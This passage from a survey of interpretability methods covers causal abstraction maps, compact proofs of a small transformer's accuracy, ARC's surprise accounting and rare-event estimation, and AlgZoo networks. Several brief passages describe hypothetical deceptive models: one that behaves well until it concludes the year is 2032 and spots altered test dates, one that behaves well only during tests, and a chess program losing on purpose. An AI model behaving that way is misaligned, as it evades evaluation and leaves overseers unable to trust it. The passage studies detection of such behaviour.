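There is also reason to expect linear maps to work. Each unit in a network starts by taking a weighted sum, so later units can readily use any information that a weighted sum can extract. But networks don't have to store everything in a linear form. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, have learned to store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear form. Researchers who permit only linear maps will miss any variable stored this way and may wrongly conclude that it isn't there.

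Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features, which together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. It calls these links parasite features. More flexible maps increase the risk, and in a grammatical agreement task they can open a spurious pathway through which the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, because the real variable may be stored non-linearly. Requiring maps to be linear therefore reduces the problem that the theorem exposes, but it doesn't guarantee that a successful map has found something the network uses.

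Another option is to allow any map but penalise complex ones. Researchers had the same debate about probes, the simple classifiers they train to read a property from a network's activations, because a powerful probe can also learn a task by itself. They tried several ways of penalising complexity, including description length, and never agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity for alignment maps either. If a rotation scores 85% and a ten-layer map scores 99%, the definition of causal abstraction gives no basis for deciding which result to believe.

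Counting the map's complexity at least makes clear that the explanation includes the map as well as the three gates. The gates are very short, but without the map they don't describe the trained network. For a layer of 16 units, a rotation is a table of 256 numbers, as many as there are weights between one such layer and the next. Only 120 of these numbers can vary independently, but that is still far more than the circuit contains. An explanation may therefore look good on the compressive standard because nobody counted its map.

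### Judging a map by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. In their view, a researcher who has even a contorted map can control the network and use the algorithm to predict what each intervention will do. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after further training, not just on inputs they have already tried.

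Their example is a child who has solved the equality puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child really uses the three-gate procedure, then a child who can tell an upward arrow from a downward one should also solve it with arrows. If the child fails, we conclude that the internal state we called "same" meant at most "same face". Similarly, a map that picks out something the network relies on should predict how it handles new kinds of input, whereas a contorted map is unlikely to, since it was built around particular inputs. Geiger and his co-authors cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

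The Pythia experiments support this idea. In the main tests, the same names could appear in both the texts used to find the map and the texts used to score it. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for scoring, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well.

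The result of testing on new cases depends heavily on how different those cases are, though. All the scores in these experiments come from interventions that the search had not used, yet the wrong algorithm still scored highly in the task with three pairs. New examples of the same kind did not reveal that error, but the maps for the untrained model failed on new names. So a researcher has to choose test cases on which a false explanation would be likely to fail, which requires some idea of how it might be false. The new names also distinguished a model that can do the task from one that can't, which is easier than distinguishing two algorithms that both give the right answers.

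### Tests where the right explanation is known

We can test how well a score works on systems that people already understand. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten such systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They include a gas of simulated particles, which the gas laws describe at a higher level; a population of predators and prey; the transistors of a 1970s microprocessor; and a transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. For each system, the team wrote down the accepted explanation, the map that connects it to the system's details, and some deliberately broken versions. They then checked whether over thirty scores distinguished the good explanations from the broken ones.

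Only causal scores did so reliably. Agreement between outputs wasn't enough, and neither were scores that favor short explanations or measure whether an explanation's variables can be read from the system's internal states. Among the causal scores, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of six planted errors that are hard to see without the right intervention.

The team's own score, the causal abstraction error, detected all six errors. It is the average disagreement between the explanation and the translated state of the system over many random interventions. It can compare intermediate variables as well as the final output. The interventions also disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies. Versions of the score that left those parts undisturbed missed two errors.

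Detecting an error usually took about 30 interventions, but rare errors took longer. The compiled transformer ranks the items in a sequence by size, and one false explanation of it was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which happens in one in 15 random sequences of 15 items. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the sequence. It hardly depended on the size of the transformer, which is encouraging for testing large models. However, an explanation that is wrong on one input in a million will pass any test of ordinary length.

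The benchmark doesn't settle the dispute about maps, because Méloux and colleagues wrote every map by hand. They acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass their test. They require each high-level variable to have its own separate part of the system, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for such a map to pass.

A good causal score is therefore a score for an algorithm and a map together. It shows that someone who uses the map can change the network's answers as the algorithm predicts, for the kinds of input and intervention tested. As the untrained Pythia models show, it doesn't establish that the network uses the algorithm when nobody is intervening. The claim that it does becomes credible when the map is too simple to do the task itself, the same search fails on an untrained network and on rival algorithms, and the result holds for new kinds of input. Even then,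 more than one algorithm may pass these tests.

The hand-built network is a rare case that leaves little room for doubt. Its map only checks whether two numbers are equal, and there are only 16 possible inputs, so a researcher can try every interchange intervention. On a trained language model, researchers can try only a tiny sample of the possible interventions.

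## A transformer that picks the largest number: short proofs as explanations

A mathematical proof can cover every input to a network without anyone testing each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, were the first to judge an explanation by the proof it makes possible. They used their knowledge of how a small transformer works to prove lower bounds on its accuracy, then compared the proofs by length and by the accuracy each guaranteed. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length.

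### The task and what the network learned

The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, and training used fewer than 2.5% of them. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks of the same design from different random starting points. Their average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

Each network has a single layer with one attention head and gives its answer at the last position in the sequence. Some of the head's weights determine how much attention each number gets, and others determine what the head copies from that number. A direct path also carries the last number around the head to the output.

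The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence (12, 30, 40, 39), the 40 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and the 39 nearly all the rest. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000. The network's other parts hardly matter. Ablating the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

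### From a mechanism to a proof

Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written once, that for any weights of this design

C(weights) ≤ true accuracy

Running C on a particular network then gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The argument is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

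At one extreme, C runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. At the other extreme, C does nothing and returns zero, since no network can be less than 0% accurate. Neither proof requires any understanding of the network. Checking half the sequences can prove a lower bound of up to 50%, so an explanation is useful only if it does better than partial checking.

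The team's "cubic" proof needs far fewer cases because it groups sequences. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions, so in the sequence (12, 30, 40, 25), a mixture of 12s and 30s can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. Gross and colleagues prove that the network must answer 40 here if it answers 40 on all the simpler sequences that keep the 40 and the final 25 and use at most one other number from the original, such as (12, 12, 40, 25) and (30, 30, 40, 25). The program therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000.

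For each combination, C assumes the least favourable order of the numbers and counts the sequences as correct only if the network would still be right. This takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. By the paper's estimates, brute force could check only about four sequences with that many operations.

A still shorter proof considers only pairs of numbers. Because attention grows with the size of the number, the proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group. It takes about 2²¹ (2 million) operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 70.2%.

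At this length, a proof's guarantee depends heavily on accounting for which quantities vary together. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to a score for some largest numbers and subtracts 5 for others, while a second part always does the opposite, so the two cancel. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately still has to allow for a total of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other. Without that step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

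The advantage over brute force grows with sequence length. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

### Proof length, accuracy and understanding

The team tried 102 proof strategies on all 151 networks, and 100 of them were variants of the shortest kind. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees but left less of the network unexplained. The team measured the unexplained part by how many free numbers one would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were right, which is about 2³⁰ for brute force and 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof. The correlation between a proof's length and how much it leaves unexplained is partly built in, because a proof has to work through the unexplained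 part case by case, which makes the proof longer.

The evidence about faithfulness is more informative. Many of the short proofs assume that a number's attention score depends only on its size. This is nearly true of all the networks, but to varying degrees. When Gross and colleagues applied the same proof strategy to every network, the guarantee tended to be stronger where the assumption was closer to the truth. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how closely the assumption held accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks.

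Compact proofs combine the three standards. C is a program that anyone can run on a new network of the same design, and its running time measures compression. The causal standard applies to the parts that the explanation treats as unimportant. A proof has to allow for the most harmful values these parts could take, which the paper calls a "pessimal ablation". If the guarantee is still high, those parts can't be responsible for the network's success. An incorrect explanation can only make the guarantee weak, not false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise note that a non-trivial guarantee generally requires a causal-mechanistic explanation.

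This also excludes some bad explanations that pass other tests. Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the whole network would pass causal scrubbing as an explanation of itself. As a proof, that explanation is brute force, and its length makes it a worse explanation. "It returns the largest number" is very short, but it proves nothing until someone shows that it follows from the weights.

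A compact proof compresses the work of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A two-kilobyte encoding of a network's weights, like Dhayalkar's, does not shorten the proof if one still has to expand it and run the network on each input. Even an explanation larger than the network can shorten the proof if it leaves less to compute for each input.

However, a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. The explanation may describe the main mechanism correctly and leave out only why the remaining parts don't interfere with it. A compact proof may also be hard to understand. Gross said that "essentially all" of the work in these proofs goes into bounding the gap between the idealised mechanism and the real weights. Almost none of it concerns what a person would want to know, which is that the head attends to the largest number and copies it.

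### How small errors add up

The short proofs lose most of their strength to errors that are tiny in the real network. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and in their product the pattern that depends on size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. When the team removed the main patterns from each matrix, what remained looked like random noise.

In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by less than 1.85. A number one step larger scores about 7 higher, so the noise rarely matters. But calculating the 1.85 means multiplying the leftover matrices in full, a slow step that a shorter proof has to avoid. The team's best shortcut shows only that the change is at most 5.67. A faster one, which never multiplies the matrices together, gives a limit of 97, equivalent to about 14 steps in size.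 The crudest multiplies together one overall measure of each matrix's size and gives 2,732, several times the difference in score between 0 and 63.

The bounds grow because a proof that doesn't include how the errors combine has to cover the case where they reinforce one another at every multiplication. In reality they mostly cancel. Using the method that gives 97 instead of the one that gives 5.67 lowers the average guarantee from about 68% to 32%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, even a researcher who understood everything meaningful in a large network might be unable to write a short proof about it.

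Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A complete account would have to describe the processes of growth and show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could stop them. Interpretability researchers usually do only the equivalent of the first part.

### Whether proofs can work for large networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a requirement because it has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour. For instance, to prove that a curve detector in an image network works, one must study its circuit and also rule out the possibility that some other unit cancels its signal.

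ARC adds that proving an absence of structure is generally hard. The digits of π look random, for example, but nobody has proved that 7 doesn't turn up more often than 3 in the long run. ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure until someone points it out. Its estimate of the largest-number network's accuracy was much closer to the true value than the proofs' guarantees were.

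The comparison with π is imperfect, because π has infinitely many digits, while a network has finitely many weights and one can always multiply them out. ARC's other example, a cryptographic hash function, is closer. It is a finite calculation that scrambles its input, and nobody knows a short proof that its output has no pattern. ARC's argument is therefore strong as a claim about the length of proofs, which matters here because a proof as long as a brute-force check explains nothing.

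Gross and colleagues reply in their paper that difficulties with proofs are really difficulties with understanding networks, and that nobody yet knows whether interpretability itself will scale. But they also suggest replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case estimates, which is close to ARC's position. In the interview with Filan, Gross said he saw no fundamental obstacle to proofs about large models if developers were willing to change the models, for example by training them further to suppress the noise. He did not expect useful compact proofs about unmodified deployed models. At most, one might save a little work by treating near-identical inputs, such as two capitalisations of a word, as one case. So Gross and ARC largely agree about existing models, and disagree mainly about whether it is worth building models that suit proofs.

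### Later work on larger models

The first proofs covered a network that had an attention head but no multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the other main component of a transformer. A follow-up, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), covered the MLP in networks that do arithmetic. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Gross helped extend the approach to a small language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories.

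Writing a new proof by hand for every network and task had been a serious bottleneck. The 2026 paper shows how to build one, in principle, from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers at once as combinations of a single set of features. The proof compares the network's activations with the crosscoder's version, layer by layer. If ε is the largest possible error after a layer, then

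new ε ≤ K · (old ε) + error added by the next layer

where K is the most that the next layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose every layer can at most double an error and adds 0.1 of its own. After ten layers the bound is already above 100, whatever the actual error is.

The guarantee for the whole story-writing model is no better than a trivial one, though the bounds within a single MLP layer are informative. Much of the error comes from several features affecting the same unit at once, so the team trained crosscoders to avoid this. On average, the strongest feature's share of the total input to a unit rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy. This makes the crosscoder easier to reason about, but errors still grow from layer to layer.

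Other researchers have proved much more limited guarantees for larger models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the simpler networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to identify its features. They take a sentence, collect the activations that altered versions of it produce at one layer, and prove a limit on how far the replacement can differ from the original anywhere in the region those activations cover. They did this for GPT-2 and for models with one to two billion weights.

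In GPT-2, the proven limits on error were much looser in later layers. Direct searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the looseness comes partly from the replacements and not just from the method of proof. Retraining one replacement to make it easier to verify reduced the limit by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would remain among the strongest when the wording changed. GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

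Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove similar local statements about attention, for example that the same words still receive the most attention when the input changes slightly. These guarantees apply only near the chosen input, whereas the proofs about the largest-number network cover every sequence it could receive. Ladner and Althoff would like to follow the possible changes through a whole language model, but they have to treat each layer separately because current verification programs can't handle a whole model.

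## A Boolean circuit and very small networks: explanations scored in bits and by prediction

ARC's heuristic explanations lack the guarantee that makes proofs so long. They rest on the assumption that a system has no structure beyond what people have pointed out, so the resulting estimate has to change if someone finds more. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a circuit computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), and each input is true half the time. Each bracket is then true a quarter of the time, so someone who treats the brackets as independent will estimate that the circuit returns "true" one time in 16. But the brackets share x₂, and the circuit returns "true" whenever all three inputs are true, which happens one time in eight. The estimate should change to 1/8 once somebody points out the shared input.

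ARC wants computers to find and use such explanations in networks too complicated for people to follow, so it doesn't require the explanations to be understandable to people. It needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. In 2024 it proposed counting bits, and in 2025 it proposed comparing an explanation's predictions with the results of random sampling.

### Counting surprise in bits

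The 2024 method is called surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

and lower is better. The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. Each time some detail of the system fits the explanation but could equally well not have fitted, we add one bit. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we accept the explanation. The terms correspond to the length of a compact proof and the strength of its guarantee, but both are in bits, so we can add them. The total has much the same form as Wilkenfeld's L(H) + L(D | H).

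ARC gives the example of a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half uses seven AND or OR gates to combine the inputs in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. The bottom half does the same with the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. Some of the connections have NOT gates, which swap true and false. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit returns TRUE for every input.

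Without an explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could have produced TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

We might first notice that the final gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate returns TRUE in three cases out of four, so the constant TRUE is now less surprising:

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

Next, we can compare the NOT gates in the two halves. Where the eight inputs enter, a connection in the top half has a NOT gate exactly when its counterpart in the bottom half doesn't. On all later connections, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, so this pattern costs 15 more bits. It means that the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between counterparts is −1 at the inputs and halves with each layer of gates, if we still treat the choice of AND or OR as random. By the final gate it is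 −0.125, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The total is

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

so the pattern barely pays for itself.

It becomes useful once we notice that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This costs 7 bits for the seven pairs. By a rule of logic known as De Morgan's law, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, and so the final OR gate must return TRUE. Nothing about the behaviour is surprising any more:

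23 + 0 = 23 bits

This last explanation is also a proof. The two before it only make TRUE more likely.

ARC decides whether to keep looking for a better explanation by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, both measured in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Here ARC had chosen the top half at random and derived the bottom half from it, so there was no further pattern to find unless one arose by chance.

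The same test shows when a lookup table is good enough. Suppose a network has memorised random yes-or-no answers to 1,000 questions. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise, and no other explanation can be expected to have a lower total. But if the network learned a rule that generates the answers, an explanation that uses the rule will have a lower total than the table. Lillicrap and Kording worried that a network's knowledge of the world might have no short description. Under surprise accounting, a long explanation of such a network can still be complete.

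The bit counts depend on which alternatives we consider. The final OR gate takes 1 bit to specify because the only alternative was an AND gate, and it would take more if the designer could have chosen from a dozen kinds of gate.

### Matching random sampling

The 2025 standard concerns a network's average output, but it can also cover the probability of a catastrophe. If a second program reads each output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, the average result is that probability.

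People usually estimate an average by running the network on random inputs, but a billion runs will probably miss an event less likely than one in a billion. Such an event can become much more common when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and keep behaving well.

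Knowing a network's structure can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. Suppose the second program reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and we know from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but we can estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately with about 3 million runs in total and multiply the results.

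ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated than this. It imagines an explanation written in a formal language that people may be unable to follow, and an algorithm, the estimator, that uses the explanation to calculate averages. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network design has a suitable estimator and every setting of the weights has a suitable explanation. They must meet four conditions:

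- The explanation is at most about as long as the network's list of weights, up to a constant factor.
- The estimator takes about as long as N runs of the network, for whatever N we choose.
- Its squared error is no larger than we would expect from averaging N random runs, which is the variance of the output divided by N.
- The estimator is "mechanistic".

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it roughly means that the estimator derives the network's average output from its structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, each a string of 20 bits, and the known structure suggests an average output of 0. We then run the network on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return only about 0.0001, because those 100 inputs are about 0.01% of the total and nothing in the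 known structure connects them to the rest. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation to get the right answer.

ARC uses an example to show how such a cautious method could keep up with sampling. A naive calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits will return 1 half the time, but it does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The gap is too large to be chance, so something must cause it. Perhaps several gates share inputs, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases, which takes less time than drawing 10,000 samples.

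As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could be the average itself, which the estimator would copy out. ARC closes the loophole by dividing the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator receives a random c and has to estimate the average output over all x for that context. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, so an explanation about as long as the list of weights could not hold a table of the answers. The limit on error applies to the average over contexts, because some contexts may be impossibly hard. For instance, a context could encode any computer program.

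This standard demands less compression than surprise accounting. The explanation can be as large as the network, but it has to shorten the work of finding averages, much as a compact proof does. The explanation is runnable only in a limited sense, since the estimator produces statistics about the network's behaviour and need not reproduce any single answer. The causal standard appears only in the word "mechanistic". ARC judges the whole method by the accuracy of its estimates, so it doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation describes the network correctly.

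An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also has a version of the principle in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself.

Hilton describes an early test of methods for estimating the probability of a rare event in language models with one to four layers. The event was that a model's top prediction was a particular word, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that used the models' activations did better than plain sampling, but the most accurate methods were forms of importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for the bias. This was a weak test of ARC's idea because the activation-based method used only the last hidden layer.

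### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Researchers were then debating whether to aim for complete explanations of networks or for partial but useful ones, and ARC presented the collection as a test for those who hope for complete ones. ARC treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of how well a network performs. It counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network's weights.

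The best-studied networks read a list of numbers one at a time and return the position of the second-largest. Each has a few hidden units, whose values it updates after each number.

The smallest of these has two hidden units and 10 weights. It reads only two numbers, a and b, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. It gives each position a score and picks the higher, and the difference between the scores has the form

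pa − qb

where p and q are positive. Their values depend on which of six regions the pair (a, b) falls in. In four of the regions, the answer is always right as long as the correct one of p and q is larger. In the other two, the network needs p and q to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. This small mismatch produces an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or roughly 1 in 13,000, as observed.

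The explanation takes about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the 10 weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, the four easy regions take 4 in total, and the two near-equalities take 11 each. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, since training probably had to tune p and q to be nearly equal. Computing the estimate takes only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. ARC then set the weights by hand so that one unit computes max(0, b − a) and the other max(0, a − b), and this version never makes a mistake.

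The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking each region separately would now take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries between the regions. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. This is the largest network that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands.

ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 weights and 16 hidden units, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, but it has worked out what some of the units do. One unit holds the largest number seen before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value. After the network reads 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the first unit holds about 0.5 and the second about 0.4. Three more units compute similar quantities, and two of these leave out one position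 when taking the largest number. But most of the other 11 units have many strong connections to one another, and ARC has not accounted for the errors in its approximations.

ARC used the idea of leaving one position out to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. This network has 22 hidden units, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 units to them, so the trained network may do the task differently. The hand-built network is therefore much weaker evidence of how the trained one works than the hand-built curve detector in InceptionV1, which responded to images much as the original did.

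ARC therefore set a challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network as efficiently as sampling does. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests testing the method on many copies of the network with random noise added to their weights. Readers soon described more of the network. One found that four units closely follow a weighted sum of the two largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. These descriptions didn't yet provide an estimate of the accuracy.

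A reader made a bolder claim in an August 2026 comment on *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano's announcement of his return as ARC's executive director. The reader reported calculating the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure that sampling gave. Such a close match is not reassuring, because even with a million samples, random error would normally make the sampled figure differ from an independent calculation in the fourth decimal place. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be "a huge milestone" for ARC.

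### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them on any input.

The method describes the activations at each layer by statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution, or bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. For example, if a unit's total follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate without any samples that the average of max(0, total) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

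Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n, the number of units per layer. The proof covers networks whose nonlinear step is a polynomial, but the method also worked in experiments with the usual max(0, z). With 256 units per layer, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

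The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. That many samples would usually include no examples of such an event.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

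In June 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on the method, which ARC said breaks down as networks get deeper. The warm-up round used networks with eight layers, and Phase 1 raised this to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling. But *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a write-up by one group of contestants, calls the analytic approach "the wrong branch". The group got better results from an improved form of sampling, which beat the contest's standard sampling by a factor of 2.2 for the same amount of computation. This is only weak evidence against ARC's view, because most of the strong entries are secret. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 submissions had scored better than their own, and nearly all of those 864 had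 no public description.

A more basic limit is that these experiments use random networks, which have no learned structure. The estimator receives no explanation, so the results show that estimates can beat sampling but don't test whether explanations of trained networks exist. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones to track.

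### Whether explanations exist and can be found

Christiano says ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. People have nearly always eventually worked out the reasons for phenomena like simulated billiard balls tending to gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm succeeding far more often than expected. He sees no reason for neural networks to be fundamentally different, although they are far larger than anything mathematicians have explained.

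The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Training finds complicated behaviour by gradually adjusting weights, and ARC hopes that a similar search can find the explanations. Christiano puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

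The record in mathematics may make both bets look better than they are, because mathematicians tend to work on problems they have some hope of explaining. A former ARC researcher, who puts the chance of full success near zero, also offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. According to the conjecture, for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple heuristic argument for it.

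His main criticism concerns networks that learn from the real world. A network might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards better explanations might then rediscover Newton's theory, which played no part in the network's behaviour. If the search instead accepts whatever the network learned without further explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" and miss a model that behaves well only during tests.

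Christiano says ARC is working first on purely computational systems, where everything to be explained has a precise definition, and will deal with data from the world later. This order seems sensible, since a method that can't explain a network with 432 weights won't explain a language model. But success on the small networks wouldn't answer the criticism, because their tasks involve no facts about the world.

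### Explanations that nobody understands

Even if ARC succeeds, its results may not deserve to be called explanations. One reader asked Christiano what an explanation of a chess program such as Leela Chess Zero would look like. He replied that it should let us predict how often the program would beat a given opponent from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. It would not explain the rules of chess to a person. If the program sometimes played badly on purpose, its estimated chance of winning would fall in those games, but the estimator's output would not show that the bad play was deliberate.

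Wilkenfeld wouldn't count this as understanding, because no person could rebuild the information from such an explanation. It might partly pass Páez's test of what people can do with a system, since someone with a good estimator could predict a lot while understanding very little. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not" interpretability.

For someone deciding whether a network is safe to use, a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe may well be more useful than a readable account of a few circuits. But an estimator gives estimates only for the events people think to ask about. Engineers could have used one to estimate how often a paper label would make CLIP misclassify an apple, but only if they had thought of labelled fruit. It would not have shown them the units that respond to written names as well as pictures, which suggest many other mistakes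 to look for.

Hilton's partial answer is that people can ask about a broad range of inputs, with names, dates and other details varied at random, so they don't have to guess exactly what would trigger the bad behaviour. They still have to write a program that recognises bad behaviour.

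## Networks that learned arithmetic: choosing between rival explanations

Mathematicians know several exact ways to do arithmetic, so researchers can compare these with what they find inside a network that has learned it. Small arithmetic networks have some of the most complete explanations in mechanistic interpretability. Even so, two teams studying the same kind of network disagreed about how it works and published different algorithms for it.

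### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but it learned to add the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

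The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. The number a sits at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. One of its frequencies is 14, which puts each number 14 steps further round than the one before, with 113 steps in a full turn. Leaving out full turns, 100 is at step 44 and 50 is at step 22. The network combines the stored values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

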